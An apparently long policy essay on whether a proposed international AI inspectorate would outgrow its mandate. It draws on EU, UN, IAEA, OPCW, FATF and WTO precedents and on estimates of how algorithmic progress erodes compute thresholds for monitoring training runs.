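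Böttner (2021), in *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, writes that the case at first looked like a repeat of an earlier dispute over ECB bond purchases, in which the German judges had deferred to the EU's court. This time they did not defer, and they obtained an explanation that the EU's court had not demanded. But they also set an awkward precedent, and in October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose independence was itself in dispute, rejected the primacy of parts of the EU treaties. If every member's judges can settle the limits of a global AI body, a government hiding a training run needs only a cooperative court to rule that the body has exceeded its powers.

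The limits on the World Health Organization (WHO) held in July 1996, when the International Court of Justice refused to answer its question about nuclear weapons. The WHO had asked whether a state that used them would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that the question was outside the WHO's competence. International organisations, unlike states, have no general powers, and the WHO's members had created it to deal with health. So it could prepare for the medical effects of a nuclear explosion, but those effects don't depend on whether the explosion is lawful.

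Upholding this limit had little practical consequence, because the General Assembly had asked a similar question and the judges answered it the same day. Judges who told an AI director that her charter didn't cover a newly discovered threat would have to leave a danger unaddressed. The case does show that judges can distinguish an organisation's job from everything that affects it. If the WHO could have judged weapons because weapons injure people, it could have judged almost any government policy.

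### Did the members want the growth?

In these cases, officials and friendly judges may have taken powers that members never meant to give, or members may have wanted the central authority to grow and could have stopped it. The EU's subsidiarity procedure offers a partial test of these two explanations because it lets national parliaments object early.

Like conferral, subsidiarity comes from Article 5, and it applies outside the EU's exclusive competences. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* explains that each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes and eight weeks to object to a proposal by sending a "reasoned opinion". If the objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter in justice and security matters, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review its proposal and explain its decision. For most legislation, a majority of votes triggers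 an "orange card", which makes it easier for the European Parliament or the governments to reject the proposal.

Parliaments have never reached an orange card, and they have reached a yellow card only three times since 2009:

| Year | Proposal | Objections | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike across borders | 12 parliaments, 19 votes | The Commission withdrew it, but denied any breach of subsidiarity |
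| 2013 | A European public prosecutor | 14 parliaments, 18 votes | The Commission kept it, and 20 members went ahead without the rest |
| 2016 | Pay and conditions of workers posted abroad | 14 chambers in 11 countries | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

Kreilinger (2016) gives the votes for the first two yellow cards. The outcomes depended on a separate rule, which set how many governments had to agree. The strike proposal and the original plan for a prosecutor needed every government's agreement, so a few opponents could block them. The law on posted workers needed only a qualified majority, and it passed. The yellow card alerted governments to parliaments' objections but added little to the power of a parliament whose government had no veto.

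The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) finds little evidence that reasoned opinions from national parliaments make the Commission change its proposals significantly. It also reports that the procedure has led to only two court cases, and the challengers lost both. The parliaments are partly responsible for the procedure's weakness. According to Kreilinger, Sweden's parliament sent 50 reasoned opinions between 2010 and 2014, while those of Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia sent one each. *National parliaments and political control of EU competences* argues that parliaments have taken too broad a view of their role but still considers them a promising check.

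The history of the EU's powers also supports the second reading well. Before the treaties mentioned the environment, governments passed environmental laws under a catch-all article that required unanimity. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler has argued that they accepted this growth in powers partly because each of them could veto every step. After the tobacco judgment, politicians preparing a new treaty could have narrowed the market article. *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* reports a consensus to keep it, apparently because the judges had shown that it had limits. Even the American wheat quotas needed approval from two-thirds of voting farmers, and 81 per cent approved them in 1941. In 1963 wheat farmers rejected new quotas, and the government had to do without them.

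Members also notice when another institution gains power. In early 2026, EU governments threatened to take the Commission to court for promising the European Parliament the same treatment as them, according to Adnkronos' *Parlamento europeo più forte*.

Consent explains more of this record than usurpation does, but the ministers who consent to an EU law often gain influence at the expense of their own parliaments. The European Parliament has complained about the Commission's use of Article 122, an emergency provision that bypasses Parliament, for an €800 billion rearmament plan. In the 2026 dispute, governments objected to requiring the Commission to explain in detail why it was using the article. They seemed comfortable with a loosely worded emergency power as long as they controlled it.

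Germany in 1998 and the Soviet Union in 1962 had also joined organisations whose majorities then wanted something they opposed. To an outvoted member, growth by majority consent looks much like usurpation. A global AI body could grow this way if most governments agreed each time that the latest threat justified one more inspection power. The critics' argument would then hold even without a scheming director, because frightened members would be enough. Defenders can answer that members who agree to each step can also refuse one, which is true of strong members and those with a veto.

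### What follows for an AI charter

Drafters can make a charter's limits harder to stretch by listing activities and quantities rather than purposes, as the contrast between the WHO opinion and the Congo expenses suggests. Express exclusions also help. In the tobacco case, the ban on harmonising health laws gave Germany a second argument. The charter should tie implied powers to listed powers, as Hackworth wanted, and say whether several small sites count as one. Limiting the body to powers "expressly" granted, as the Articles of Confederation limited Congress, would go too far. Congress had to ask the states for money and often didn't get it, which is one reason the states replaced the Articles.

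However a charter is worded, someone must judge whether the body has exceeded its powers, and each obvious candidate has a fault. If the body judges its own powers, the charter binds it only when it agrees. A permanent court attached to the body would be more independent, but judges whose job is to make a treaty work may interpret the body's powers broadly. Rulings against the EU are rare, which is consistent with this bias but does not prove it, since good legal advisers also prevent cases that the EU would lose. National courts do not have this bias but may favour their own governments. After the PSPP ruling, Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento suggested a mixed chamber of EU and national judges for disputes over competence. An AI charter could include a similar chamber, which would be easier to create at the founding than after a dispute.

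The right to bring a case matters as much as the choice of judges. Germany could challenge the tobacco directive on its own, but a UN member cannot ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, because only UN organs and authorised agencies may do so. So in 1962 the majority that had approved the spending also controlled whether the judges would review it. In an AI body with the same rule, a government that objected to the director's inspections would need the support of members that might want the inspections to continue in order to have them reviewed.

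Judicial review is also slow. The tobacco case took a little over two years from directive to judgment, and the dispute about bond purchases took five from the ECB's decision to the German ruling. But an inspector can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in an afternoon. A charter therefore has to specify whether the director may act before the court rules. Waiting would protect the member, but it might also give a developer time to finish a forbidden training run.

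### Taxes, police and marketing cards

The American cases are the best known, but they make a global body look more dangerous than it would be. When the Supreme Court reads a federal power broadly, the federal government has tax collectors, marshals and prisons to enforce it. Congress can also switch from one power to another. In 2012 five justices thought that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, but the court ruled that the penalty for not buying it was a valid tax. The judges in the expenses case read the UN's powers just as broadly, but two large members still refused to pay.

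The EU is somewhere between the two. It has no police force, and national officials and judges apply most of its law. But it can fine members that disobey its court, and it has deducted unpaid fines from the funds it owed them. A member that receives large EU payments is therefore less free to ignore an adverse ruling than a UN member is.

Federal cases are a reasonable guide to how lawyers stretch a text, but not to what happens when a member refuses to accept the result, unless the AI body controls something its members can't do without. In Filburn's case, officials never had to seize his wheat. They refused him a marketing card, which meant that anyone who bought from him risked having to pay his penalty. A global AI body would have a similar hold over developers, without any police of its own, if every customer demanded its safety certificate.

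## What became of global bodies with narrow mandates?

Governments, like courts, can change an organisation after its founding. They can give it new jobs, stop funding it, ignore it or leave. The same questions apply to several global bodies that started with a narrow mandate: what the founders wanted the body to do, what was added later, who pushed for the addition, who could have stopped it, and whether the body ever acquired force of its own.

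### Inspectors in the building next door

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to make sure countries did not use its help for military purposes. The second task grew when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to *safeguards*, a system of accounts and inspections meant to reveal whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

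For the next two decades inspectors mostly checked the material that governments declared, where governments said it was. After the Gulf War of 1991 they found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. It had gone "virtually undetected" despite yearly visits to declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting.

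The inspectors who uncovered the programme had far more than their usual powers, because the UN Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country and could back them with sanctions. Even so, Iraqi officials held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found key documents. The IAEA counted more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years.

None of this applied to other countries, so the agency's members both reinterpreted the existing agreements and wrote new ones. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board of Governors, the group of member governments that supervises the agency, affirmed that inspectors could already check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The text supports the Board's reading, even though it looks like competence creep. The agreements cover "all" nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and the governments that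 drafted the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material the country reported.

Powers that the old agreements didn't support went into a separate treaty, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A government that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and must usually admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request. Signing is voluntary. By 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol, but Iran, which signed in 2003, has never ratified it. If the director of the AI body had to extend her powers this way, she would need each government's consent to enter the smaller sites, and the governments she most wanted to inspect could refuse.

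Enforcement is up to the IAEA's member states, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015) points out. The agency's statute requires it to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, and the Board must report any country that breaks its safeguards agreement. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six such cases since the agency began. One was North Korea, which refused inspectors access to two sites in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

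How much a report achieves depends on the Council's permanent members. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, Russia and China joined the others in imposing sanctions. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Sending the finding to the Council required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, 2026), which the Board did not pass until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the step as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions. In October, both countries voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda.

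By then inspectors had access to only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power plant, and could not verify what had become of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The year before, the agency's inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field and drawn conclusions about 179 states. They cover most of the world, but they can't force a determined government to let them in. An "IAEA for AI" would share that weakness.

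### Naming the attacker

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with a 1993 treaty that requires them to destroy their chemical weapons and bans them from making more. During Syria's civil war, OPCW investigators could report that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. From 2015, a joint team with the UN named those responsible, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in the Security Council in 2017.

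Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify the attackers in Syria, more than the required two-thirds of votes cast. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. The treaty does not list attribution among the staff's duties, and supporters relied on the members' general power to promote the treaty's purpose. That makes the decision closer to competence creep than anything the IAEA's Board did.

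The new team's first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. A year later, the organisation's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. Syria remained a member and still had to admit inspectors. A government had lost a protection it valued because other members outvoted it, but the only power they added was to state who had carried out an attack.

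### Laws for every country at once

The Security Council has a broad mandate, international peace and security, but for most of its history it used its binding powers on particular conflicts. Then, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every country to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The resolution has no expiry date and doesn't define terrorism. Much of its content came from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had ratified, so the Council bound every country to rules that most governments had not yet accepted.

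In 2004 the Council did something similar for weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 requires governments to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, had objected to the Council acting as the world's legislature, but voted for the resolution. In 2017 the Council ordered countries to build systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, to identify terrorists.

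These resolutions are the best historical support for the critics' claim that fear is used to justify one power after another. The Council acted within weeks on a subject that frightened nearly everyone, and what it added in 2001 is still in force. Any of its five permanent members could have vetoed the resolutions, but none did. Other UN members had no veto and no court to appeal to. But the Council has no police to enforce its laws, and many governments carried them out slowly or partly.

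In October 2001, Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, learned that the UN Security Council had put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, as the Council required. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he could ask to be removed from the list only through a government. He sued in the EU's courts, where the judges who first heard the case thought they had almost no power to review a measure that carried out the Council's orders.

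The EU's highest court disagreed in 2008. It examined the EU regulation that applied the Council's resolution in Europe, without claiming to judge the resolution itself. It found that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to effective judicial review and to property, and annulled it as far as it concerned him. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for his listing and froze his assets again. He won a second time in 2010, and the highest court upheld that judgment in 2013.

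The Council had meanwhile changed its procedure, partly because European governments faced contradictory obligations. In 2009 it created an independent ombudsperson to examine removal requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the Council's members unanimously reject it within 60 days or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012. The limit worked because the Council needed European authorities to freeze European bank accounts, but he waited eleven years to be removed, and few people on such a list have the money for two rounds of litigation.

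### A list that banks obey

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against dirty money and publishes the names of countries that fall short. In world finance, being named is much like being denied the marketing card that officials withheld from Filburn. The FATF has no founding treaty, and its recommendations aren't legally binding. The leaders of seven rich democracies set it up in Paris in 1989, mainly to stop drug dealers from laundering their profits. A former chief of staff of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, cites it in IPS Journal as proof that governments can create a body quickly when they concentrate on what it should do.

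The task force's remit has since widened as new concerns arose. Members extended the standards to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorist financing in October 2001. Since 2012 the standards have also covered the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The founders gave the task force a limited term, but ministers kept renewing it and made the mandate permanent in 2019. An expiry date in a body's charter therefore doesn't guarantee that its mandate will end.

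When the task force lists a country, it asks its members to scrutinise or restrict dealings with it, but much of the pressure comes from banks, which don't want the risk of doing business there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in 2021 that being put on the milder "grey" list cuts the flow of capital into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. Most countries have now committed to the task force's standards, although only its members, about forty governments and regional organisations, write them.

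Of all these bodies, the task force has expanded furthest beyond its founding mandate and has the most power over governments, even though it has a small staff and no inspectors with a right of entry. It works by consensus, so its members can block a new standard, and they agreed to each extension of the mandate. A poor country outside the group couldn't block any of these changes. It can refuse to comply, but it then risks losing access to the banks it needs for most foreign trade.

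### A court that one member could empty

When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they gave it an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal in a trade dispute. Under the earlier system, the losing country could block a ruling, but a WTO ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the WTO could let the winner raise tariffs against it.

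Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, report that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The WTO had been given no authority over the environment, but it affected environmental law because its rules came with a working court and the environmental treaties had nothing comparable.

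American governments of both parties complained that the WTO's judges invented obligations, especially by restricting the duties a country may put on imports sold below their normal price. Members can in principle rewrite a treaty if they dislike how judges read it, but trade talks had become too slow for that. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree tariff cuts in 1947, while the talks that produced the WTO took 125 parties 91 months. The only control the United States could use alone was to block the appointment of judges, which requires consensus among members, and from 2017 it blocked every one. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear a case.

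A country that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that has no judges. In 2020, the EU, China and some others set up a substitute for disputes among themselves. About 130 members have asked to fill the vacancies, and the United States has refused more than 80 times. A single member was therefore able to stop what it saw as overreach, but only by disabling the court for everyone, including countries that were content with its judges.

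Founders of an AI body could separate those two effects. According to IPS Journal, countries assess one another under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention by a consensus-minus-one rule, so the country under review can't block its own report. If the WTO had appointed judges by the same rule, one country could not have emptied the court without persuading at least one other to object too.

### What governments refused in 1946

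The strongest global body that major governments voted on was never created. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock once the authority was working. The Security Council would punish offenders, and its permanent members could not use their vetoes to protect them.

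The plan would have made cheating easier to detect. Inspectors of nationally owned plants must work out whether the owners are cheating, but if an international authority owns the plants, anyone else running one is breaking the rules. The ban on vetoes addressed the problem that later made the Iran referral symbolic. But Moscow would not accept the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and admit foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs, and a majority friendly to Washington would have controlled the authority. Soviet delegates proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, which the Americans rejected because nobody could have verified it.

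In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the report in the Security Council, and the talks broke down over the next two years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it none of the ownership powers Baruch had wanted.

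| Body | Founding job | Main addition | Who pushed for it | Who could stop it | Force of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Promote nuclear energy and prevent its military use | Search for undeclared material | Member governments, after Iraq | Any country, by not accepting the protocol | None |
| OPCW | Verify a ban on chemical weapons | Naming attackers in Syria | Britain and its allies | Over a third of votes cast | None |
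| Security Council | Keep the peace | General laws on terrorism and weapons | Chiefly the United States | Any permanent member | None without members |
| FATF | Fight drug-money laundering | Terrorist and weapons financing | Its rich members | Its members, not outsiders | None, but banks react to its lists |
| WTO Appellate Body | Hear trade appeals | New obligations, according to Washington | Judges, on the American account | Any member, by blocking appointments | None, but winners may raise tariffs |
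| Baruch's authority | Own dangerous nuclear activities | Never founded | The United States | The Soviet Union | Would have owned the plants |

In four of the five bodies that governments founded, members drove the growth. Officials helped, but the secretariats did not grow against the will of every powerful member. The EU's record is similar, in that consent explains more of its growth than usurpation does. The members' consent is less reassuring to countries that had no part in the decision. A government on the task force's grey list has lost some of its freedom to other governments, and it makes little difference to that government that the task force's staff in Paris are few and unarmed.

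### Half alive

These five bodies are a poor sample because they are famous. Of the 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. The count covers organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The 218 include any that showed no activity for ten years. About a hundred of them merged with another organisation or passed their work to a successor, so states abandoned the work altogether in roughly a fifth of the 561 cases.

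The organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and half of them died within two decades. Death rates rose around the two world wars and again after the Cold War. Global organisations survived much better than regional ones. Technical and scientific organisations survived better than most, and security organisations did worst. On these figures, a global body that sets technical standards for AI would have a good chance of surviving, but one that members regarded as a security organisation might not. Organisations with broad functions also outlived those with a single narrow purpose, which gives the staff of a narrow body a reason to seek more functions for it.

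An organisation can survive without achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified each of 70 international economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and similar factors would predict. If it was active but trade fell short, she called it a zombie. About 52 per cent of these yearly observations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. The same organisation can appear in all three groups. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, failed to hold a full meeting for eighteen years and then revived.

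Gray found that organisations had more vitality when their secretariats could act on their own authority and their headquarters were in cities where able people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US government gives diplomats posted there, which was nothing in Brussels and 50 per cent in Freetown. The finding on authority is awkward for anyone designing a limited body, because the independence that alarms critics is correlated with functioning at all. But the correlation may arise because members give more independence to organisations that already work well, and trade depends on much besides the officials who promote it.

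Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) is the best-known account of how officials enlarge their own role. They argue that international officials have authority because they apply impersonal rules and know things others don't, and that this lets them define the problems they work on. When officials at the World Bank and elsewhere expanded "development" to include basic human needs and the reform of whole economies, they gained reasons to place advisers in finance ministries and to involve themselves in family planning. Once "security" included human rights, UN officials could justify interventions that had little to do with one state attacking another.

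An AI body could grow this way without changing any number in its charter, by deciding that "safety" includes unemployment or children's mental health. The pressure to expand need not come from its staff. IPS Journal criticises the Security Council's discussion of AI for leaving out these harms, and calls for evaluators of frontier systems to consider AI's effects on people as well as its dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Finnemore themselves reject the idea that officials always want their organisations to expand, noting that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed expansion.

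*Global Governance Unbound?* (2024), which analyses 3,571 papers that IMF staff published between 2004 and 2018, suggests that this kind of growth is real but modest. Over that period, staff wrote more about climate change and gender equality and less about the stability of national economies, which is the fund's main job. The fund also made larger and more frequent loans to countries that had suffered climate disasters or improved on gender equality. The paper distinguishes the range of subjects an organisation covers from its power to constrain governments, which can shrink even as the range grows. International judges, for instance, have become more cautious as governments have criticised them. An organisation that takes on more subjects with a fixed budget does less about each, so wider scope may leave it weaker.

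### The largest member leaves

The United States has begun withdrawing from some of these organisations, which tests how much they need it. Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2025, and the country left a year later. The organisation lost its largest funder and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. In July 2025 his government gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international organisations and agreements, including the UN's framework treaty on climate change.

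The American government did stay in the IAEA, and it was one of the four governments that proposed the September resolution on Iran. Its choices suggest that a powerful member keeps the bodies it finds useful and can leave the others with little immediate harm to itself. An American exit would matter far more to an AI body than it does to UNESCO, because the AI body's most important sites would be in the United States.

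An organisation can survive a member's exit. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, while the departure of a dominant regional power can prompt reforms and bring countries back. The health organisation still operates with a smaller staff. Most of these bodies seem more likely to run short of money and members than to control anyone. Critics should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that an ordinary AI inspectorate becomes a Leviathan.

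### Uranium has fewer uses than chips

This record should lower the estimate more for some designs than for others. None of these bodies controlled a resource with as many uses as compute. Highly enriched uranium is used mainly in bombs and certain reactors, so a country without it can still run its hospitals and tax office. The chips that train a frontier model can also be used for drug research, weather forecasting, bank fraud detection and military planning. A body that could switch them off could threaten to do so in almost any dispute. Finance is the closest comparison, since most activities need a bank, and the task force is also the body that gained the most influence over governments. But it doesn't own the banks, which decide for themselves how to treat a listed country.

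The record also contains few strong bodies because governments refused to create them. The Soviet Union rejected the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, so we never learned whether it would have stayed within its mandate. The IAEA's restraint shows how an inspectorate behaves when it depends on its members for enforcement, but we can infer very little from it about a body that owns what it regulates.

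One old, small-scale exception is the commission that European governments set up after the Crimean War to clear the mouth of the Danube for shipping. They expected the work to take two years, but the commission acquired its own ships, police and courts, and lasted until the eve of the Second World War. Even so, it remained a river authority. Merchants who disliked its tolls could send their grain by rail, and the surrounding governments eventually took its powers back.

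## Would the work itself push the body beyond its mandate?

The Danube commission expanded beyond its mandate even though its work hardly changed from year to year. An AI inspectorate's work would change constantly, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If its charter names a fixed compute threshold, a growing number of dangerous systems will fall below it. Even a director with no personal ambition could then have a sound reason to ask for more power every year or two.

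### From 29,000 chips to a few dozen

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and runs at 40 per cent of that, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The developer therefore needs about 29,000 chips. (The first example needed 100,000 because that run had to finish within a month.) If better methods divide the necessary computation by *g* each year, then after *t* years the same capability takes

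29,000 / *g*ᵗ chips.

That comes to about 1,070 chips after three years with threefold improvement a year, or 134 with sixfold improvement. The calculation assumes the same chips, the same 100 days and a steady rate of progress. It leaves out better hardware, although computation per dollar grows by about 30 per cent a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

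Estimates of *g* are uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for pre-training, the first stage of training, halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached a similar figure of 3.5-fold using a different method. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold. A second method in that paper gives a median of tenfold, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

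In February 2026 Ho gave a higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Counting all stages of training, he guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure, but for *catch-up* progress, meaning how fast the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. It estimates that this computation fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged, and forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for an inspectorate worried about copies of a dangerous system. The method is fragile, since the results for single capability levels run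 from twofold to 30,000-fold. Yet a critic who called it unreliable in the comments on the paper still forecast that the computation needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

| Improvement a year | Where the rate comes from | Chips after 1 year | Chips after 3 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's and MIRI's ranges | 14,500 | 3,600 | 10.8 |
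| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9,600 | 1,070 | 6.8 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4,800 | 134 | 4.2 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 2,900 | 29 | 3.3 |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation for catch-up | 1,400 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 580 | Less than 1 | 1.9 |

Sixteen H100s is the size up to which MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters unmonitored. The smallest numbers in the table are arithmetic, not engineering. The weights of the top open models fill about a terabyte, according to Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, and four H100s have less than a third of that in memory, so the model would have to shrink as well. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett of the pause debate.)

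All these rates also come from years when companies could train models as large as they could afford. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help more as training runs get bigger. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, which someone has to build first. A cap on training might therefore slow the progress that undermines it. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a lasting limit on computation might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap would probably provide more time than the table implies, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more.

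### A lower number, a test or an end date

At threefold a year, the director would need her tenfold cut in the threshold after about two years. At tenfold, she would need one every year, which would be very hard to get under a charter that requires every member to ratify the change. The members could lower the threshold, test what models can do instead of counting operations, or let the control lapse.

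A lower threshold keeps the charter exact but brings in many more owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for 100. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would therefore make the list of candidate sites between eight and ninety times as long. Many of those sites have no AI chips, but inspectors would have to establish that. Founders could authorise part of the reduction in advance, for example by letting the threshold fall threefold a year to a floor of 1,000 chips. Going below that floor could require a full amendment, so that members would still decide whether to include small owners.

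Capability tests target dangerous abilities directly, so they would catch a dangerous model trained on a small cluster and clear a harmless one trained on a large cluster. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and the body can test only the models it knows about. A capability standard is also less precise than a compute threshold. Anyone can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but officials would have to choose the tests, the experts and the passing score to decide whether a model is "able to help make a biological weapon." Peter Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Switching to tests might reduce the number of inspections, but it would give the director much more discretion.

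Letting control lapse is the only choice that needs no new powers. The founders would treat the threshold as a way to gain a few years for safety research, and the body's reach would shrink without any amendment to the charter. This makes sense to a government only if it expects the same system to be less deadly in five years.

Such a government may try to slow improvement in methods. Peter Barnett thinks some restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, would likely be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. The body would then supervise what people study as well as what they build, and the critics' warning about surveillance would begin to apply. Interviewing researchers would achieve little once AI systems did the research.

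Some regulators face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. The computation used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for this reason. A body that supervises only the most advanced systems of the day can keep raising its threshold and stop supervising older ones, but a body that must keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands has to keep lowering it. If founders write "frontier AI" into a charter without saying which of these two jobs they mean, they leave the director to decide.

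### Models that already exist

A threshold based on training computation covers a shrinking part of the AI activity that matters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Peter Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. Developers also get better answers from "reasoning" models by letting them run longer, so part of a model's ability no longer depends on the computation spent in training. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

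To supervise the running of models, inspectors would have to know which model each chip is running or what its users are asking for. They would learn a great deal about a bank or a ministry from its users' requests. It would be easier for the body to stay limited if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on many chips, because those chips will mostly be in large clusters that inspectors already watch.

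Peter Barnett expects that a developer who had trained a dangerous model would need continued monitoring even if it claimed to have deleted the model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone.

Open release makes the problem much worse, because anyone can keep a terabyte of weights on a portable drive. Before release, a global body needs the power to delay a handful of developers. Afterwards it would have to find every cluster able to run the model, and Matthew Barnett's reasoning about watching everyone would apply almost in full. This is a decent argument for giving the body a narrow power over the release of weights and using it early. The drawback is that officials would decide what people may publish, and they would sometimes hold back harmless models.

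### What inspectors can find

The body would also have to find covert projects, whose owners declare nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as the clusters a project needs get smaller.

| Size of site | What satellites show | What electricity records show |
|---|---|---|
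| 10,000 H100s, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | A large, steady load, like that of a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 H100s, about 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's | A steady load that is harder to tell from other customers' |
| 100 H100s, about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One mid-size customer among millions |

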